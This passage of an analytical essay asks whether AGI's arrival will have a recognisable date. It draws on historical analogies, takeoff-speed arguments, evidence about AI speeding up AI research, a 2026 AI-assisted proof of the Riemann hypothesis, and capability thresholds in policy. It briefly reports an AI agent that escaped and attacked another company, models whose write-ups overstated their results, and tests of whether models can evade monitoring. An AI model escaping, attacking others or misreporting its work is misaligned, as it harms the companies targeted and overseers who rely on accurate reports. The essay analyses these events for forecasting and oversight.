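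Some critics accept that AGI has no natural boundary but still think particular thresholds matter. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* concedes that labels for levels of ability are crude, but uses them because the levels "correspond to crucial thresholds" in AI's effects on society. It reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, a standard no human meets. This standard leaves fewer borderline cases, but most of the change people care about could happen before a machine meets it.

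Ord prefers a threshold based on consequences, such as the point at which AI could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These would matter more to most people than a test score, but they aren't easy to date either. Nobody can directly observe that a machine could take over, and it would take years to establish that unemployment was permanent. Toner's suggestions include a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. People would notice that, but perhaps too late to do much about it.

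Narayanan and Kapoor raise the most serious exception to their own argument. They doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, because data collection, computing costs and researchers' tendency to crowd into the same ideas would all get in the way. But they concede that they could be wrong. If AI systems could keep improving themselves, progress in methods might accelerate without bound, and some effects on the world might be sudden even if wider diffusion stayed slow. They therefore want early-warning systems for self-improvement. They still hold that AGI is not a milestone, because they say AGI and self-improvement could arrive in either order and far apart, but self-improvement may itself be a milestone.

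The exception looks more likely than it did in May 2025. One sign was METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports another, OpenAI's first "High" rating for self-improvement, but cautions that most of the evidence still comes from the companies.

Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, thinks self-improvement can in principle be checked, because either a system is improving its own successor without human direction or it isn't. Altman's remarks suggest that only the extreme case is so clear. In 2025 he called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of self-improvement. In November 2026 he said there was no clear line, but his answer was "absolutely not" on AI designing the next model and improving itself without human supervision. AI's share of the research could rise from a tenth to nine-tenths without any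 obvious break. Whether people still supervise the research is easier to define, but outsiders would have to trust the company to tell them.

### Three claims about the date

People who say that AGI will have no recognised moment may mean that it will have no definite arrival date, that it will have one but nobody can know it at the time, or that people could know the date but will not agree on it.

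The Industrial Revolution illustrates all of these reasons. Historians often say that it began in Britain around 1760. French writers were using the phrase by the early nineteenth century, but it became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject were published in 1884, more than a century after the revolution began.

There is probably no fact about which year the Industrial Revolution began, because cotton, iron and steam power developed at different speeds. Similarly, someone who knows every score in every year of the invented example still can't name the year AGI arrived without choosing a definition.

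Other facts existed, but people at the time could not know them. Nobody in the 1790s compiled national accounts, so nobody knew how fast output per person was growing. Economic historians later estimated that it grew by well under 1% a year until about 1830. At half a percent a year, output per person rises only about 5% in a decade, which a bad harvest or a war could easily hide.

Some facts were unknowable at the time because they depended on later events. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description depends on when the war ended. Similarly, people in 1769 could know that James Watt had patented an improved steam engine, but not that historians would treat it as part of the start of an era.

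Finally, scholars with much the same evidence can disagree about when a change happened. The economist W. W. Rostow dated Britain's "take-off" to the two decades after 1783, while later researchers found a much slower acceleration. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Broad Timelines* suggests studying how historians settle on sharp dates for eras without clear boundaries. Their methods might produce a usable date for AGI, though it would be chosen by convention.

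Statements about AGI's arrival make different claims about its date. When Altman says that AGI isn't a moment in time, he is denying that there is a correct date for its arrival. When he says that he and an interviewer would name different years, he is predicting disagreement, which could happen even if one of them were right. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the Astra briefing. He was leaving the date to be judged in hindsight.

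Narayanan and Kapoor combine two of the claims. They say that no level of ability has special significance, which implies that there is no threshold to find, but also that people can recognise AGI in retrospect. People can't find a threshold in retrospect if there never was one, so the two claims are consistent only if "AGI" means something like "a system that went on to transform the economy". Whether a model released this year is AGI would then depend on what people do with it over the coming decades, just as what counts as the start of the Thirty Years War depended on what happened afterwards. This is a coherent use of the word, but few people mean it when they ask whether AGI has arrived.

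Commentators disagreed about what the Hugging Face break-in showed. Elon Musk posted that "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent advances that included the incident. Steven Boykey Sidley, one of the South African experts TechCentral consulted, also took it as a sign that the singularity had begun. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not prove this, because the agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, had not set its own goals and could not sustain itself. All three knew that an agent had escaped and attacked another company. More detail about the attack would not have settled their disagreement, because they had different standards for what counts as a sign of the singularity.

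The right remedy depends on which view is correct. If the date can't be known at the time, people need better measurements or more patience. If people only disagree about the date, it helps to settle the criteria and appoint a judge beforehand. If there is no fact about the date, people can still agree on a boundary, as legislatures do when they set the age of adulthood at 18 even though people mature gradually.

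OpenAI proposed a boundary of this last kind at the end of November 2026. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay, credited to Altman, Brockman and the company, that calls for shared limits on AI as it passes successive thresholds of ability. OpenAI would base these thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. (A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.) Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing a threshold. At the first one, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the models. Because perplexity falls smoothly, any limit on it would be arbitrary, like a speed limit, but a company could record the day its model crossed it.

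## What could make the arrival unmistakable?

Companies can set a date for AGI by agreeing on a threshold, but such a convention may not be needed. If machines gained abilities in a few months that people had expected to take decades, they would soon meet every definition of AGI, and few people would care exactly which month counted as its arrival.

The arrival of AGI could be unmistakable if machines' abilities jumped suddenly, or if machines had begun to improve machines. People might also recognise AGI by a single feat too famous to miss. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was the best test of that idea so far.

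### How big is a jump?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity in years of earlier progress. The method is to take a quantity that people have tracked for some time, extend its trend, and see how far above the line a new system lands:

size in years = (new score − score the trend predicted) ÷ usual gain per year

A sudden jump in measured progress doesn't guarantee a moment that everyone recognises. If the best chess programs have been gaining 50 rating points a year, a program that comes out 250 points above the trend is a five-year discontinuity. In 2007, the record on a Swedish ranking of chess programs jumped by slightly more than five years of earlier progress. This was hardly a public event, since a machine had beaten the world champion ten years before.

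Jumps of more than ten years' progress are rare in any technology. AI Impacts had verified about five, including nuclear weapons (in explosive power for a given weight), high-temperature superconductors and rocket cars. It excludes quantities that nobody is trying to improve and those that start from zero, since the first scooter of any new brand would otherwise count as an infinite jump.

With a base rate that low, anyone who expects a discontinuity near AGI needs a reason to think AGI would differ from other technologies. AI Impacts reviewed eleven proposed reasons in 2018 and found none convincing, though it called the question open.

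One reason is that humans are vastly more successful than other apes, yet little evolutionary time separates them, so a small improvement in a brain may bring an enormous gain in what it can do. AI Impacts replied that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, and that people may owe their success more to language and shared inventions than to cleverer individuals.

The arrival could also be unmistakable if intelligence rests on one simple algorithm that researchers could find in a single step. But few of the many simple things people have invented caused sudden jumps in progress. Deep learning may already be that algorithm and have needed only more hardware and adjustment. Language models fit this possibility better, and it leads more naturally to steady improvement than to a jump.

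The argument from uneven skills deserves more weight than AI Impacts gave it. A machine can replace a person completely only when its weakest ability is good enough, and by then its other abilities may be far above human level. The first machine to meet the strictest definition of AGI would then be superhuman in most ways. AI Impacts answered that people usually start using a machine's strengths long before it can do the whole job, as drivers did with satellite navigation. It conceded that this isn't true of every strength. If a computer thinks very fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't make use of its speed. Uneven skills spread out the dates on which machines meet different definitions of AGI, but they could also make the last of those dates the most dramatic.

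Steady improvement can also have a sudden effect when it passes a threshold. For example, boats get a little better each year until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts replied that people who foresee a large payoff will spend heavily to reach it early, so the gain after costs tends to be smooth. That is a reasonable point about value for money, but the boat's arrival would still be obvious to the people on the island.

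### Machines that improve machines

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion could happen without a jump. If AI does much of the work of AI research, each improvement brings the next one sooner. AI Impacts notes that this could feel like a discontinuity to people living through it, though strictly it isn't one, because each step is only a little faster than the last. The explosion could also begin well before anyone recognised general human-level AI, since the machine would only need to be good at AI research.

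The invented machine with five abilities shows what this would do to the date. It took seven years to get from 100 points in most abilities to 100 in all of them. Now suppose that the feedback starts when it meets the first of those definitions, and that each year's worth of progress takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took:

| Time for each year's worth of progress, compared with the one before | Time between the two definitions |
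|---|---|
| The same | 7 years |
| 90% | 4.7 years |
| 70% | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 1 year |

In the bottom row, the whole argument about which definition to use would last about a year. In the second row it would still go on for nearly five. (No real process could keep shrinking like this for ever, so the sums are only good for a few steps.)

The most important question is whether research gets harder faster than the researchers get better. AI Impacts notes that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else, so someone must show that this one is exceptional. The table also assumes that progress on all five abilities speeds up together. AI might mainly speed up progress on abilities that a computer can score automatically, such as programming, and leave the others at their old pace. The last definition would then still be met as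 late as before.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case against a sudden arrival in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that for almost anything people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build, so if many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first. The world would therefore have very powerful AI before it had overwhelmingly powerful AI, and the earlier systems would already be changing the economy.

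He also gave a definition that anyone can check, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output has been growing at about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

A slow takeoff in this sense would still be the fastest economic change in history, and Christiano stressed that it would bring large effects sooner than a fast one. Nobody could miss several years of growth at 19%. People would have trouble naming the exact day of the arrival, but their dates would differ by only a few years, whereas historians' dates for the Industrial Revolution can differ by a century or so. World output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, so neither kind of takeoff is visible in the figures yet.

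His argument is more convincing about what researchers will see than about what the public will. If a company doesn't release its intermediate models, gradual progress can look like a sudden jump to the public. This already happens to some extent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released any of them by early November.

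### Has the speed-up begun?

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. METR fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In AI Impacts' terms, OpenAI has since been making about seven years of progress at the earlier rate every year, though as a steeper slope rather than a single jump.

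In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki links these numbers to abilities. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

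The factor of seven is partly due to how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the models improved enormously. The gains came from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Pachocki himself attributes most of the steep fall to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation. The figures are good evidence that this kind of progress has sped up, but weak evidence that AI is the reason.

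METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Scores on a broad index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If the company as a whole moved only twice as fast, either staff greatly overestimated their gains or other bottlenecks took up most of the time they saved.

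Outsiders can't check the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid speeding up other developers.

Tests in which AI had to do research by itself have mostly gone badly:

- In October 2026 Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.
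- AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial in which agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both results. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within a day, and they finished with more than half of their budget unspent.
- METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very fast. According to The Decoder's article on the test, the two best achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

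These results are compatible with the acceleration at Anthropic, because people there still choose what to work on. METR heard that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its agents put in 3.1 working days for every eight hours of human labour. They rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

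Machines are therefore already helping to improve machines, but they still need people to do it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds a reason to doubt that they will manage without people as soon as some forecasters expect. OpenAI's data on its own use of AI suggest that the length of real tasks its agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

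Epoch AI's experience suggests that people might not notice the arrival quickly. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, but could establish this only with scores from the following year and a half.

### A feat that people named beforehand

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The organisations behind Lean certified it the next day.

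Several people had said beforehand what such a proof would mean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would be the least of anyone's problems. He later helped to check the proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for more than twenty years that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In December 2024 he told readers to imagine how they would feel if they heard that an AI had proved the hypothesis, and to feel that way immediately, because the news was predictably coming.

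After the proof, Yudkowsky wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had named as a warning sign "over the last three decades". There seems to be less evidence for this than his claim suggests. The clear examples that the mathematician Olle Häggström and others quote are from 2024. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) thought he remembered an earlier one from a 2019 post by Scott Alexander, but he looked it up and found that Alexander had written about a different problem, P versus NP.

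Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. A week earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Many forecasters there seldom update their numbers, so they probably expected it somewhat sooner than those dates suggest. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and suggested "maybe 2050". One of the few exceptions was Matt Schwartz, whom Mowshowitz mentions in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Schwartz won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt with a bet made at even odds in December 2024. In July 2026 somebody on X also posted a story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, the day of the certification.

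Naming the problem beforehand strengthened the evidence. AI had solved many famous problems earlier in 2026, but sceptics could reasonably ask whether those problems just happened to suit machines. People had chosen the Riemann hypothesis before seeing the result. A sceptic could still say that it must have been easier than everyone thought. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares accepted this, but replied that finding far more efficient AI methods might then be easier than everyone thought too.

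### Historic event or arrival of AGI?

People recognised the proof as a historic event almost immediately. Two days later, Häggström wrote that nothing in the history of mathematics seemed remotely comparable to that autumn, and that mathematicians were in shock and didn't know what would be left for them to do. The sports and culture site Defector wrote that "Math died last week." VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) said that "the threshold has clearly been crossed".

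Even so, there was more than one candidate for the date. On 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, and Häggström called that day arguably the most earth-shattering in the history of mathematics. Six weeks later he was considering whether 20 November should replace it.

People did not agree that the proof meant AGI had arrived. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, came closest to treating it as an arrival. According to Hindustan Times, he said it showed that AI had passed the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field, and that inventing the atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison. He wrote that other fields needed specialised knowledge and context, but that a lack of raw intelligence no longer held the models back.

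Wang's argument depends on the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity, that tasks which are harder for people require more of it, and that a machine with enough for the hardest task has enough for the rest. Chess players assumed the same before Deep Blue. The assumption is more plausible this time because the systems involved can do many things besides mathematics. But in the same month, Anthropic's best public model matched the professional on only 41% of freelance projects, many of which are much easier for people than number theory.

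Yudkowsky made a narrower claim. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too weak for a bomb but shows that the process works. He expected the methods to make AI very good at anything that people can test conclusively, which includes part of AI research. Häggström was frightened for the same reason, and thought that the best systems might be able to start improving themselves within months.

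VentureBeat did not go as far as calling the moment the singularity, because human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the first strategies. It also reported that Shane Legg of DeepMind, who had kept the same AGI forecast for well over a decade, moved it forward five days after the proof. Defector's writer admitted that "my goalposts are mobile", and defended moving them as reasonable when everything is changing. The writer also said that the breakthroughs did not yet matter to readers' lives at all, but had withdrawn some cash in a panic over what AI might do to encryption.

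Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, felt "only a small lurch" because earlier advances in mathematics had already changed his expectations. Yudkowsky had recommended this in 2024, and it is a sensible way to form beliefs. But people who follow the advice are shocked a little at a time over several years, so the best-informed observers may be the least likely to experience any single event as the arrival.

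Naming a feat in advance can evidently produce a date that nobody disputes, but that is the date of the feat, not necessarily of AGI's arrival. Sutherland and Yudkowsky had offered the Riemann hypothesis as a warning, and no group had agreed beforehand that a proof would count as AGI. Even if one had, critics could still have objected that a single theorem is a narrow test of a general ability.

### Acting on a single ability

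Companies and governments have taken drastic steps in response to particular AI abilities without deciding whether any system is AGI. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. The company gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was in practice at finding them.

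That jump is far smaller than the one in computer chess in 2007. Anthropic acted far more because of what people could do with the ability than because of the size of the jump. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, denied that there was evidence of an important step towards broad superintelligence. He noted that METR's widely shared graph covered only software tasks and required only a 50% success rate. He may well have been right, but the restriction made sense either way, since a model can break into a bank's computer systems without being generally intelligent.

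An executive order had called for a voluntary arrangement under which companies would show the American government their top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department went further, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal order did not depend on any official declaring that AGI existed, so Anthropic could not escape it by arguing that AGI did not exist.

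Recognising AGI's arrival was supposed to show people when to take precautions, and thresholds like these can serve much of that purpose. They can also do so earlier, because a jagged system may become dangerous in one respect years before it meets any definition of AGI. But they cover only the dangers that somebody has thought to test for. Pachocki says developers may not be testing today for the abilities he expects next. A hacking threshold also doesn't help a government judge when to prepare for mass unemployment.

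Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that a limit based on loss alone can stop the wrong model. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of abilities, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

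A threshold can also be crossed unnoticed, just as AGI might arrive unnoticed. Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public version of the company's August report understated the acceleration. METR had access to private data and published its review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July, but still could not say definitely whether the models had crossed the threshold.

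Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. The auditors might spot a crossing within weeks, but the public would learn of it only if the company let them publish what they saw.
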